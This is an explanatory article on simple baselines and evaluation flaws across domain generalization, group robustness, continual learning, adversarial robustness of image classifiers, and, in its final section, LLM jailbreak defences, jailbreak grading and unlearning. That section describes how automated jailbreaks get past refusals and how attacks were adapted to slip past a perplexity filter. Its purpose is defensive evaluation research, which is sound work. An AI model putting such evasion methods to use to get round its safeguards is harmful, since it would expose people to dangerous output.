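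With a vision transformer, the average rose from 61.1% for ERM to 78.6% for ERM++. Some of this gain probably comes from pretraining, because ERM++ started from the newer DINOv2 weights, while earlier work had rarely tried anything but CLIP. Pretraining also raises a question about the benchmark, because sketches are not a new domain for a network that saw many of them in pretraining. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) recommends using weights from self-supervised pretraining, which needs no labels, and testing each algorithm on several unseen domains. It also warns that information about the test domain can leak even under DomainBed's protocol, through the range of settings researchers choose to search.

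### Balancing the data

A related problem arises when a model does well on average but badly on a small group. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photos, the task is to tell whether a person is blond. The 162,770 training photos include 22,880 of blond women and only 1,387 of blond men. A classifier can score well on average by treating signs that the person is a man as evidence against blond hair, but it will then get many blond men wrong. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the combination of class and attribute for which the model is least accurate.

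Group DRO, the best-known method for this problem, weights these groups instead of domains, so it needs to know every training example's group. Just Train Twice (JTT) avoids this by training a model briefly, then training a second model on data in which the examples the first one misclassified appear many times.

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tried simpler remedies. One discards examples at random until every group is as small as the smallest. For CelebA, this leaves 5,548 photos, about 3% of the data. Another keeps every example but draws from small classes more often. They tested each method with 50 random combinations of settings and ran each combination five times.

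| Method | Uses group labels in training | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| JTT | No | 75.6 | 85.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 74.1 |
| Reweight classes | No | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 |
| Subsample groups | Yes | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

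Group DRO has the best average only because of MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, where it wins by more than eight points. On the other three datasets together, discarding data to balance the groups does slightly better, at 82.2% against 81.3%. It is also much faster, taking 5 minutes per pass through the data instead of 39. Discarding data to balance the classes instead did worse, averaging 69.6%, so discarding data isn't always safe.

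*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) offers an explanation of this effect in linear classifiers. If the data have heavy tails, meaning extreme examples are fairly common, a large group will contain more extreme examples than a small one. A classifier that has to separate all of them moves its boundary towards the small group. Discarding data from the large group until the groups are the same size makes the extremes similar on both sides, and the boundary moves back.

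The selection rule mattered here too. All the methods in the table used a validation set with group labels to choose their settings. Without those labels, JTT's average fell by 19.7 points and ERM's by 15.6. JTT's appeal was that it does not need group labels in training, but it evidently needs them to choose its settings. Idrissi and colleagues conclude that group labels are more useful for choosing a model than for training one.

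### Learning from a stream

In continual learning, unlike domain generalization, the training data arrive over time, and the learner can keep few or none of them. A common test divides the ten MNIST digits into five tasks, so that the network trains on 0s and 1s, then on 2s and 3s, and so on up to 8s and 9s. A network that simply trains on each task in turn ends up labelling everything as an 8 or a 9. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Training on the later digits changes the weights that recognised the earlier ones, and the new data contain no examples of the earlier digits to correct this.

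Some methods for preventing forgetting penalise changes to weights that were important for earlier tasks. Others store a few old examples and mix them into later training, or reserve part of the network for each task.

Prabhu, Torr and Dokania, in *GDumb* (2020), proposed a baseline that makes no attempt to prevent forgetting. The name stands for Greedy Sampler and Dumb Learner. The sampler fills a memory with $k$ slots:

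1. When an example arrives, compute each class's fair share, $k$ divided by the number of classes seen so far.
2. If the example's class is new, or holds less than its share, store the example. If the memory is full, first delete a random example from the largest class.
3. Otherwise, ignore the example.

Suppose the memory has six slots and the stream begins with photos of dogs. The first six fill the memory. When cats arrive, each of the first three replaces a dog, which leaves three of each, and the sampler skips all later cats and dogs. When horses arrive, the first two replace a dog and a cat, which leaves two of each animal.

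When asked for predictions, the learner trains a new network from scratch on only the memory. It uses the same training settings for every dataset, without tuning.

Prabhu, Torr and Dokania tested GDumb on ten of the many ways researchers had set up continual learning. In a class-incremental test, the model must choose among all the classes it has seen. In a task-incremental test, it is also told which task each image belongs to, so on MNIST it might only have to choose between 4 and 5. An online method may train on each example only once unless the example is in memory, while an offline method can go over the current task's data many times. The table gives GDumb's accuracy, in percent, next to that of the best rival in the same comparison.

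| Setting | Data and memory | GDumb | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-incremental, online | MNIST, 500 images | 91.9 | 87.9 |
| Class-incremental, online | CIFAR-10, 500 images | 45.8 | 40.0 |
| Class-incremental, online | CIFAR-10, 1,000 images | 61.3 | 49.3 |
| The same, with tasks that overlap | CIFAR-10, 500 images | 45.8 | 29.6 |
| Class-incremental, offline | MNIST, 4,400 images | 97.8 | 97.9 |
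| Class-incremental, offline, 20 tasks | CIFAR-100, 2,000 images | 45.2 | 63.8 |
| Class-incremental, offline, 50 classes and then one at a time | CIFAR-100, 1,000 to 2,000 images | 58.4 | 61.4 |
| Task-incremental, offline | TinyImageNet, 4,500 images | 45.5 | 56.0 |
| Task-incremental, offline | TinyImageNet, 9,000 images | 57.3 | 56.0 |
| Task-incremental, online | CIFAR-100, up to 1,105 images | 60.3 | 68.5 |

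GDumb won every online class-incremental comparison, often by a wide margin. It did worse when the other methods could train at length on each task. On CIFAR-100 with 20 tasks, it was nearly 19 points behind a method called BiC in accuracy averaged over the run, and by the last task it scored 24.1% to BiC's 46.9%. Its memory held 2,000 images across 100 classes, so its final network had trained on only 20 images per class.

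On TinyImageNet with 9,000 stored images, GDumb beat the rivals that also store images by at least 7 points. *GDumb* reports that margin over all ten competing approaches, but PackNet, which stores no images, was 1.3 points behind. With 4,500 stored images, GDumb lost to PackNet by more than ten points.

GDumb also trains quickly. It took 60 seconds on an older graphics card, while the fastest rival took 105 seconds on a newer one and the slowest took 87 minutes. These times are for a single training run, though. A robot that needs an up-to-date classifier every minute would have to retrain GDumb every minute, whereas most rivals always have a network ready.

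### Does GDumb avoid the problem?

An obvious objection to GDumb is that it doesn't learn continually. It discards its network each time it retrains and ignores every example it doesn't store, which is 99% of the data on CIFAR-10 with 500 slots. *Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations* (2024) argues that this dismisses the value of learning directly from the stream. Prabhu, Torr and Dokania don't claim to have solved continual learning, and GDumb's 45.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 is too low for deployment.

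Still, the complaint makes the other methods' online results look worse. With a memory of the same size, those methods could learn from the whole stream as well as from the stored images, yet they produced worse models than a network trained only on the stored images. In the offline test with 20 tasks, BiC did gain a lot from the examples it couldn't keep, so the complaint is stronger there.

Another objection is that the memory limit is artificial. A thousand CIFAR-10 images take up about 3 megabytes, and the whole training set takes up about 150. Almost anyone who can store a neural network has room for that. *FETCH* (2024) gives other reasons not to keep data: privacy rules and licences may forbid storing raw images, and large images do take up a lot of space. But a privacy rule that forbids keeping 50,000 photos of patients probably also forbids keeping 500, so GDumb would not be allowed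 either. The tests with a small memory apply to users who may keep some data but not much, and it is hard to think of many real cases.

Researchers have since used GDumb to study the memory itself. Because all of GDumb's accuracy comes from what it stores, *Smaller Is Better* (2021) used it to examine whether a fixed-size memory should hold fewer good images or more images of lower quality. *FETCH* keeps GDumb's sampler but passes each image through a fixed pretrained network, stores a compressed version of the output, and then retrains only the final classifier.

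### Random and pretrained features

Prabhu, Sinha and colleagues, in *RanDumb*, removed the memory altogether. RanDumb converts the raw pixels of each image into features with a random transformation, fixed before any data arrive, and trains a linear classifier on the result. The transformation approximates a standard measure of the similarity between two images $x$ and $x'$:

$$k(x, x') = e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x' \rVert^2}$$

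RanDumb's features approximate a similarity score that is 1 for identical images and falls towards 0 as their pixels differ more. RanDumb stores no examples and goes through the data once, one image at a time. Its features never change, so they can't be forgotten. It beat deep networks that learned their features continually on many of the standard benchmarks.

RanDumb is a random control, in the sense used earlier, for the features that online continual learning methods learn. It also answers the complaint about GDumb, because RanDumb's classifier learns from every example in the stream. According to *Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations*, which describes the same method, GDumb shows that a model trained on the final memory can recover the performance of methods that try to reduce forgetting, while RanDumb shows that the features those methods learn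 during training are worse than random ones.

That finding applies to online learning with little or no stored data, where a network gets few updates, and doesn't show that learned features are bad in general. *Random Representations for Continual Learning*, a summary by Precog, the IIIT Hyderabad research group that took part in the work, adds a result for pretrained networks. Training only a linear classifier on the frozen features beat most methods that keep adjusting the network or learn special inputs, called prompts, for each task.

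### Methods or benchmarks?

There is evidence that differences between good and bad methods can show up on DomainBed. A larger network, longer training, averaged weights and better starting weights all raised scores by several points, so the benchmark had plenty of room for improvement when the elaborate algorithms only tied with the simple baseline. The ties are therefore fairly good evidence against the algorithms, at least in that setting. Colored MNIST is an exception, because selecting models on the training domains hid a difference that appeared under oracle selection. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also doubt that some of the tasks are reasonable, since anyone who really needed to classify cartoons would collect and label a few.

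Idrissi and colleagues found that all four datasets have very unequal groups, and that balancing the groups was enough to match Group DRO on three of them. A new method that succeeds on those three may only have found another way to balance the data. Group DRO's extra machinery helped only on the fourth, MultiNLI.

*GDumb* challenged both the benchmarks and the methods. Its MNIST results count against the benchmark, because 4,400 stored digits are enough to train a good classifier and a method hardly needs to remember anything else. The two offline tests on CIFAR-100 use the same photos, but BiC beat GDumb by 19 points when the classes came in 20 tasks and lost by 11 when 50 classes came first and the rest arrived one by one. Prabhu, Torr and Dokania suggest that methods like BiC, which correct a network's bias towards recent classes, get worse over a long series of small tasks. A researcher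 could therefore make either method look better by choosing how to divide up the data. The online CIFAR-10 results are instead evidence against the methods, because GDumb left a lot of room for improvement and the rival methods didn't improve on it.

The results with pretrained networks are harder to interpret. If a linear classifier on frozen features beats most continual-learning methods, the methods may be poor, or the pretrained network may already have learned most of what the test requires. The ERM++ results are ambiguous in the same way, because its advantage with vision transformers partly reflects the network's starting weights. In both fields, comparing a new method with its baseline is informative only if both start from the same weights.

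## Early stopping and adaptive evaluation in image-classifier robustness

Research on adversarial robustness studies images that have been altered on purpose, whereas domain generalization deals with images that differ from the training data by accident. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. For example, a classifier may call a photo of a horse a truck after a change that a person wouldn't notice.

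To compare classifiers, researchers limit how much an attacker may change each image. The usual limit on CIFAR-10 is 8/255. Each pixel has three colour values between 0 and 255, and the attacker may change each value by at most 8. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier gets right whatever the attacker does within the limit, and robust error is the remaining share. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for classifier robustness, lists an ordinary network that gets 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images right and has a robust accuracy of zero.

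### Training against the worst case

The standard defence is adversarial training, which trains the network on altered images. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), by Aleksander Madry and colleagues, framed it as a change to ERM's objective:

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell(f_\theta(x_i + \delta), y_i)$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, $x_i$ and $y_i$ are a training image and its label, $\ell$ is the loss, and $\delta$ is a change that moves no colour value by more than $\epsilon$. The inner maximum is over changes to each image and gives the one that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is over weights and gives those that keep the loss low on the changed images. With $\epsilon = 0$, the objective is ordinary ERM.

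Suppose network A has an average loss of 0.1 on clean images and 4.0 on the worst permitted versions of them, while network B has 0.4 and 0.9. A is better under ERM's objective but worse under adversarial training's. Nobody can compute the worst-case loss exactly for a deep network, so adversarial training approximates it with a short search on every image. The usual ten-step search makes each training step take about nine times as much computation, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

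### Stopping early

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that long adversarial training can make image classifiers less robust. In standard training, test error rarely gets worse, so people normally train for as long as they can. With adversarial training on CIFAR-10, robust test error dipped to 43.2% just after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, even though the loss on adversarially altered training images kept falling. They call this robust overfitting and found it on all four datasets they tried.

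| Dataset | Permitted change | Lowest robust error during training | Robust error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The effect was smaller on CIFAR-10 under another common way of limiting the change, with error rising from 28.4% to 31.1%. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) showed the same rise and fall in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a smaller network.

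Early stopping, an old remedy for overfitting, means keeping the version of the network that did best on held-out data during training. Rice and colleagues argue that it accounts for virtually all the reported gains of newer algorithms over plain adversarial training. Their main example is TRADES, a 2019 method that adds a loss term to balance accuracy on clean images against robustness. Its reported robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10 had seemed a substantial algorithmic improvement.

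That figure also came from a network saved partway through training. When Rice and colleagues ran the public TRADES code to the end, the method's advantage nearly disappeared.

| Method, CIFAR-10 | Best point in training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| TRADES, as published | 43.4% | not reported |
| TRADES, rerun | 44.1% | 50.6% |

TRADES appears to gain eight points over plain training if we compare TRADES at its best point with plain training at its end. If both stop early or both run to the end, they are within about a point of each other. Because the tests behind these figures differ slightly, Rice and colleagues also used the TRADES paper's network and attack. Plain training then reached 42.3%, slightly better than TRADES. Under Rice and colleagues' own, somewhat stronger attack, plain training reached 43.2% and TRADES 45.0%.

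All of these best points were chosen using the test set, the same fault as DomainBed's oracle. To check how much this mattered, Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images and stopped when robust error on those was lowest. With a smaller network, this gave a test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the best point on the test set, so the fault made little difference.

They also tried other remedies on the smaller network. Penalising large weights, blanking out patches of images and blending pairs of images all left the error at the end of training at 48.8% or higher. Larger networks also overfitted but still did better than small ones. The only remedy that clearly improved on early stopping was adding 500,000 unlabelled images, with labels guessed by an ordinary classifier. This reduced the error to 40.2% when combined with early stopping. Without early stopping, the error averaged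 47.1% because it varied a lot from one pass through the data to the next.

The claim about "virtually all" newer algorithms goes further than the detailed comparison with TRADES. If early stopping matches the best published score, it also matches the weaker ones, but some of the weaker methods might have improved with early stopping too. Rice and colleagues did establish that a comparison between two robust classifiers means little unless both stopped training by the same rule.

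### Why a hidden weakness looks like strength

Rice and colleagues provided a baseline that competed with TRADES but left TRADES's own score almost unchanged. Other researchers lowered the scores of defences by testing them with stronger attacks. This doesn't require a competing method, because a defence with a reported robust accuracy of 50% and an actual one of 0% is no more robust than an undefended network.

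Scores can fall this way because nobody measures robust accuracy directly. Researchers run an attack $A$, which returns one altered image $A(x)$ for each image $x$, and count how many the classifier $f$ still gets right. Over $n$ test images,

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{n} \sum_i \min_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i + \delta) = y_i]}_{\text{true robust accuracy}} \;\le\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{n} \sum_i \mathbf{1}[f(A(x_i)) = y_i]}_{\text{measured robust accuracy}}$$

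where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The left side considers every permitted change, and the right side considers only the one that the attack found. A weak attack therefore always flatters the defence.

Most attacks follow the gradient, which shows how each small change to the image would affect the loss. Suppose 90 of 100 test images have a permitted change that fools the classifier, and a good search finds all 90. The measured robust accuracy is 10%. If a new processing step makes the gradient useless and the same search finds only 30, the measured robust accuracy rises to 70%. But all 90 harmful changes may still exist, and an attacker who searches another way could find them.

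*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) named this problem obfuscated gradients. A defence can cause it by including steps that have no gradient, by adding randomness, or by chaining so many computations that the gradient vanishes or explodes. The paper points out that a defence that takes ten seconds to fool is no more robust than one that takes one second.

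Gradient masking can also be accidental. The rounding error that hurt maximum softmax probability can reduce a very confident classifier's gradient to zero. In one published CIFAR-10 model, it left the standard attack with almost no gradient to follow.

### Two audits of published defences

Athalye and colleagues studied every defence accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the network and had no mathematical proof. There were nine such papers, including one that proposed a way to detect adversarial examples and was not strictly a defence. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. Their attacks completely circumvented six of these and partly circumvented the seventh, reducing its accuracy on handwritten digits to 55%.

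| Defence | Data | Accuracy claimed under attack | Accuracy after the re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-encoding pixel values | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| The same, with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Cleaning images with a generative model | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |

The two defences whose claims held were adversarial training, with 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, and a variant of it that made a much weaker claim. Adding pixel re-encoding to adversarial training lowered its accuracy to 30%, and adding the cleaning step did not improve it. Adversarial training alone was a simple baseline that neither combination beat.

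The paper that proposed pixel re-encoding already contained evidence that its direct attacks were missing images that would fool the defended network. Images designed to fool a different network reduced the defended network's accuracy to 67%, while direct attacks left it at 80%. An attacker with full access can also use the images from the other network, so direct attacks should do at least as much damage.

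Athalye and colleagues concluded that researchers must test a defence with an adaptive attack, designed after the defence is final and with full knowledge of how it works. If the defence changes, it needs a new attack. A year later, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gave guidelines for such tests and observed that most papers proposing defences were quickly shown to be incorrect.

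By 2020, nearly every paper that proposed a defence included some adaptive test. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, asked whether these tests were good enough. They selected thirteen defences from three leading conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS), each illustrating a different idea, and reported the results for all thirteen.

All thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues tested had much lower accuracy under attack than their papers claimed, and most were no better than a baseline model without the defence. The original papers had often reused an attack built for an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. The successful attacks were simpler than the ones in those papers and used only known tools, so Tramèr and colleagues blame the way researchers ran their tests, not a lack of technique. They contacted the research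 group behind each defence, and all but one, which did not reply, acknowledged that the attacks worked.

Two of the 22 defences in the two audits kept their claimed robustness. This doesn't estimate how often defences fail in general, because the first audit was complete but covered only one year of one conference, and the second chose papers for variety. The evidence against each individual defence is stronger, since one successful attack refutes a claim of robustness. Rice and colleagues, by contrast, had to show that their comparison with TRADES was fair, and a better-tuned TRADES could still reopen the question. But an adaptive test can't show that a defence works, so the two remaining defences might still fail against a better attack.

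### A standard test

Designing an attack for every new defence takes a lot of expert time. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a test that anybody can run. It combines four attacks that need no tuning and counts an image as robust only if all four fail.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, their ensemble of attacks, on more than 50 models from 35 papers. For all but two models, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported, and for 13 the gap was more than 10 percentage points. Croce and Hein attribute many of the inflated scores to badly tuned attacks. Someone proposing a defence has little reason to tune the attacks against it, just as someone proposing a new method has little reason to tune the baseline.

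RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard test and restricts the kinds of models it accepts, because a fixed test is unreliable for some designs. Tramèr and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, and the RobustBench paper likewise states that they cannot be standardized. The leaderboard therefore also lists a "best known" robust accuracy, which includes results from outside researchers who attacked a particular model.

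One of the thirteen defences in the second audit keeps only the largest activations in each layer. It scores 18.50% under AutoAttack and 7.40% under a stronger attack. More recent entries show why this difference matters for rankings. MeanSparse and a method based on differential equations each add a component to an existing adversarially trained network. The table shows their robust accuracy on RobustBench in April 2026.

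| Added component | Data | Network without it | With it, AutoAttack | With it, best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, first network | CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, second network | CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Differential equations | CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

In every row, the component appears to help under AutoAttack but makes the network slightly less robust under the stronger attack, so ranking models by the AutoAttack column alone gives the wrong order. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) ranks models by that column and names MeanSparse the most robust on CIFAR-10, at 75.28%. RobustBench ranks it second, behind the network it was built on.

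### Progress from data and scale

Robust accuracy has risen a lot since 2018, even under these stricter tests. The table gives the best known robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for some RobustBench entries. All of them use the same family of networks, and a label such as 34-10 gives the depth and width.

| Entry | Network | Added training images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madry and colleagues, 2018 | 34-10 | none | 44.04% |
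| TRADES, 2019 | 34-10 | none | 53.08% |
| Unlabelled data, 2019 | 28-10 | 500,000 real | 59.53% |
| Plain training with early stopping, 2020 | 34-20 | none | 53.42% |
| Best entry without added images, 2024 | 34-20 | none | 58.09% |
| Synthetic data, 2023 | 70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 73.71% |

Plain adversarial training with early stopping still matches TRADES under AutoAttack, although the early-stopped network was twice as wide and TRADES was tested against very slightly smaller image changes. Four more years of research without extra images improved on early stopping by less than five points. The 2019 model trained with 500,000 extra images still beats every entry trained without any. The largest gains came from combining larger networks with tens or hundreds of millions of synthetic images. *Revisiting Adversarial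 Training at Scale* (2024) also credits extra images for the records on CIFAR-10 and larger models for gains on ImageNet.

Extra data probably helps partly by preventing robust overfitting. Rice and colleagues saw no severe overfitting when they added unlabelled images, and a network that sees a new image at nearly every step has little to memorise. Algorithms still contribute something, and TRADES remained useful after early stopping matched it in 2020. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their leading network with the TRADES objective, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists that network first on CIFAR-10.

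Robust networks also make more mistakes on unaltered images, and papers on robustness rarely report how many more. Bunzel compared the 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with ordinary networks. On CIFAR-10 with the usual perturbation limit, the robust networks were on average 7.6 points less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. On ImageNet, the gap was 8.5 points. About half of the comparisons across all datasets used a related design because nobody had published a score for the exact one. The leading robust CIFAR-10 network classifies 93.68% of unaltered images correctly, about a point below the ordinary network on RobustBench but almost six points below the best ordinary classifier.

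Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated how robust classifiers could become with larger networks and more data. They trained networks of 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images each and fitted a curve to the results. The curve levels off at a robust accuracy of about 90%. Reaching that accuracy would take around $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times what their best network used, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 modern chips. They cite this difficulty on such a simple dataset as a reason to doubt that anyone can make much larger models robust, including language models.

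People may not do much better than 90% either. In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the altered images that had fooled their best network. They estimate that about 10% of the altered test images no longer look like what their labels say, so a classifier that agrees with people is marked wrong on them. Earlier research had found that images designed to fool a robust network are also more likely to fool people, so the estimate may depend on the network under attack. Bartoldson and colleagues recommend changing the test so that attacks can only produce images that still fit their labels.

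## Simple baselines for jailbreak defences and unlearning

Companies train chatbots to refuse some requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chatbot to answer such a request anyway. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tested how well simple defences, mostly borrowed from work on images, hold up against automatically generated jailbreaks. The pixel limits used in tests of image classifiers make little sense here, because a jailbreak doesn't have to look normal, so the tests limited the attacker's computing budget instead.

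### Three simple defences

Those jailbreaks usually contain gibberish, so the first defence is a filter for strange text. It uses perplexity, the measure that Melis and colleagues used to compare language models. A prompt $X$ with $|X|$ tokens passes the filter if

$$-\frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{i} \log p(x_i \mid x_{0:i-1}) < T$$

where $p$ is the probability a language model gives to token $x_i$ after reading the tokens before it. Gibberish gets low probabilities and therefore a high score. Jain and colleagues set the threshold $T$ to the highest score in a standard collection of plainly worded harmful requests. The filter lets all of those through and leaves the model to refuse them, so it can only catch jailbreaks that read oddly. A stricter version checks every stretch of ten tokens separately.

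The second defence has ChatGPT paraphrase each prompt before the model receives it, which is meant to remove the gibberish while keeping the request. The third, retokenization, randomly splits words into smaller pieces, such as "studying" into "study" and "ing", to break up any unusual combination of tokens that a jailbreak depends on.

The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded against two small open models. The last column shows the loss in answer quality on ordinary instructions, as measured by AlpacaEval.

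| Defence | Vicuna | Guanaco | Cost for ordinary prompts (Vicuna, Guanaco) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No jailbreak, no defence | 5% | 31% | none |
| Jailbreak, no defence | 79% | 96% | none |
| Perplexity filter, ten-token stretches | 0% | 0% | flags 15% and 16% of prompts |
| Paraphrasing | 5% | 33% | quality falls by about 10% and 15% |
| Retokenization | 52% | 52% | quality score falls by 7 and 4 points |

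Paraphrasing cut both models' rate of harmful answers to about what it was without a jailbreak. It did little for a third model, Alpaca, which answered 95% of harmful requests even without a jailbreak. Retokenization at best halved the jailbreak's success rate, and on a fourth model, Falcon, the rate rose from 70% to 78%.

The filter stopped every attack on these two models, but rejecting one in seven customer prompts would be impractical for a company. Across five models, the stricter filter flagged an average of about 9% of ordinary prompts, and the plain one about 6%. Jain and colleagues suggest using the filter only to decide which prompts need a closer look. For example, paraphrasing only the flagged prompts would spare most users the loss in quality that paraphrasing causes.

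They also tried adversarial training, the standard defence for image classifiers. Generating one jailbreak could take hours, so they trained on harmful prompts that people had written instead. This only reduced the jailbreaks' success rate from 96% to 95%.

This is the reverse of the pattern for image classifiers, where filters and preprocessing usually failed and adversarial training held up. Jain and colleagues attribute the difference to the difficulty of searching through text. Existing attacks on language models took 100,000 to a million times as much computation as attacks on image classifiers. When Jain and colleagues built jailbreaks to get past the filter, the attack became weaker, and at most about a third got past the stricter version. An attacker who knew the paraphrasing model could defeat paraphrasing more easily.

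They warned that better attacks might change these results. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (Thaker, Maurya and colleagues, 2024) reports that filters can also be brittle under later adaptive tests, which target a particular defence.

### Measuring whether a jailbreak worked

A defence's score depends on how researchers decide whether a jailbreak has succeeded. Many only checked whether the model had refused. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) argue that this greatly exaggerates success, because a model can fail to refuse and still give a useless answer. One earlier paper had claimed 43% success against GPT-4 with a simple jailbreak, but when Souly, Lu and colleagues tried to reproduce the result, the answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

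Their alternative asks a language model to grade each answer:

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

Here "refused" is 0 or 1, and the other two grades run from 0 to 1. If a model doesn't refuse but rambles, and gets 0 for being specific and 0.25 for being convincing, its score is about 0.13. A check for refusals would count the same answer as a complete success.

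To test the graders, Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate answers to 17 kinds of jailbreak and used the median rating for each of 1,361 answers. The table shows how far above the human ratings each grader scored on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column shows how well each grader's ranking of jailbreaks agreed with the human ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement and negative values mean the order tends to be reversed.

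| Grader | Average excess over human rating | Agreement on ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 0.48 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4 asked how harmful the answer is | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench, a trained classifier | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT | 0.01 | 0.85 |

Searching responses for refusal phrases overestimated jailbreak success by nearly half the scoring scale and tended to rank less effective jailbreaks higher. HarmBench, developed at about the same time as StrongREJECT, did almost as well.

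Souly and colleagues then re-measured 37 jailbreak methods on 313 forbidden questions. On GPT-4o, only two methods averaged above 0.5, and most scores were far below those in the papers that introduced the methods. The models were still not safe, because an attacker who tried every method and kept the best answer to each question would have averaged 0.95 or more on all three models tested.

The scores were inflated partly because earlier sets of questions were poor. Some questions had no answer, and others weren't really forbidden. In the popular AdvBench collection, 24 of the 520 requests were for the same thing, bomb-making instructions.

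Jailbreaks also make models less capable. To separate ability from willingness, Souly and colleagues tested jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model with its refusal training removed. Dolphin answers harmful questions without a jailbreak, so any drop in quality must come from the jailbreak. They also gave GPT-4o harmless exam questions with the jailbreaks applied. In both tests, the jailbreaks that were best at avoiding refusals tended to produce the worst answers.

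Weak attacks made defences for image classifiers look stronger than they were. A lenient grader makes jailbreaks look stronger than they are, and it can do the same for defences. If a jailbreak produces only nonsense and the grader counts it as harmful, a defence that turns the nonsense into a refusal will appear to have prevented harm, even though the nonsense was harmless.

### Unlearning by fine-tuning

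A refusal leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model, where a jailbreak may reach it. Unlearning tries to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data. The data might contain hazardous knowledge, a copyrighted book, or facts about a person who has asked for them to be removed. Retraining from scratch without the data would do this exactly, but it costs too much for a large model, so most methods fine-tune the existing one.

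They use a forget set $D_f$ of questions $x$ and answers $y$ to remove, and a retain set $D_r$ to protect other knowledge. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, write the general objective as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in D_f}\big[\ell_f(y \mid x; \theta)\big] + \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in D_r}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ assigns to the answer $y$ given $x$, and $\lambda$ controls how strongly training protects the retain set. The second term is the ordinary training loss. The methods differ mainly in the forget loss $\ell_f$.

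**Gradient ascent** uses $\ell_f = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the ordinary training loss with its sign flipped. Lowering the answer's probability from 0.5 to 0.01 takes the loss from −0.7 to −4.6, and the loss has no lower limit. Training can therefore keep lowering the probability long after the answer has become unlikely, which can wreck the whole model. Adding the retain term gives gradient difference.

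**Negative preference optimization (NPO)** puts a floor under the loss. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that the original model gave to the answer, and $\beta$ is a setting, its loss is

$$\ell_f = \frac{2}{\beta} \log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

The NPO loss can't go below zero. With $\beta = 1$, it starts at 1.39, when the trained and original models assign the answer the same probability, and falls to 0.19 once the trained model is ten times less likely to give that answer. By then NPO's gradient is about 18% as large as gradient ascent's, so unlearning slows down before it does much damage to the model's other abilities.

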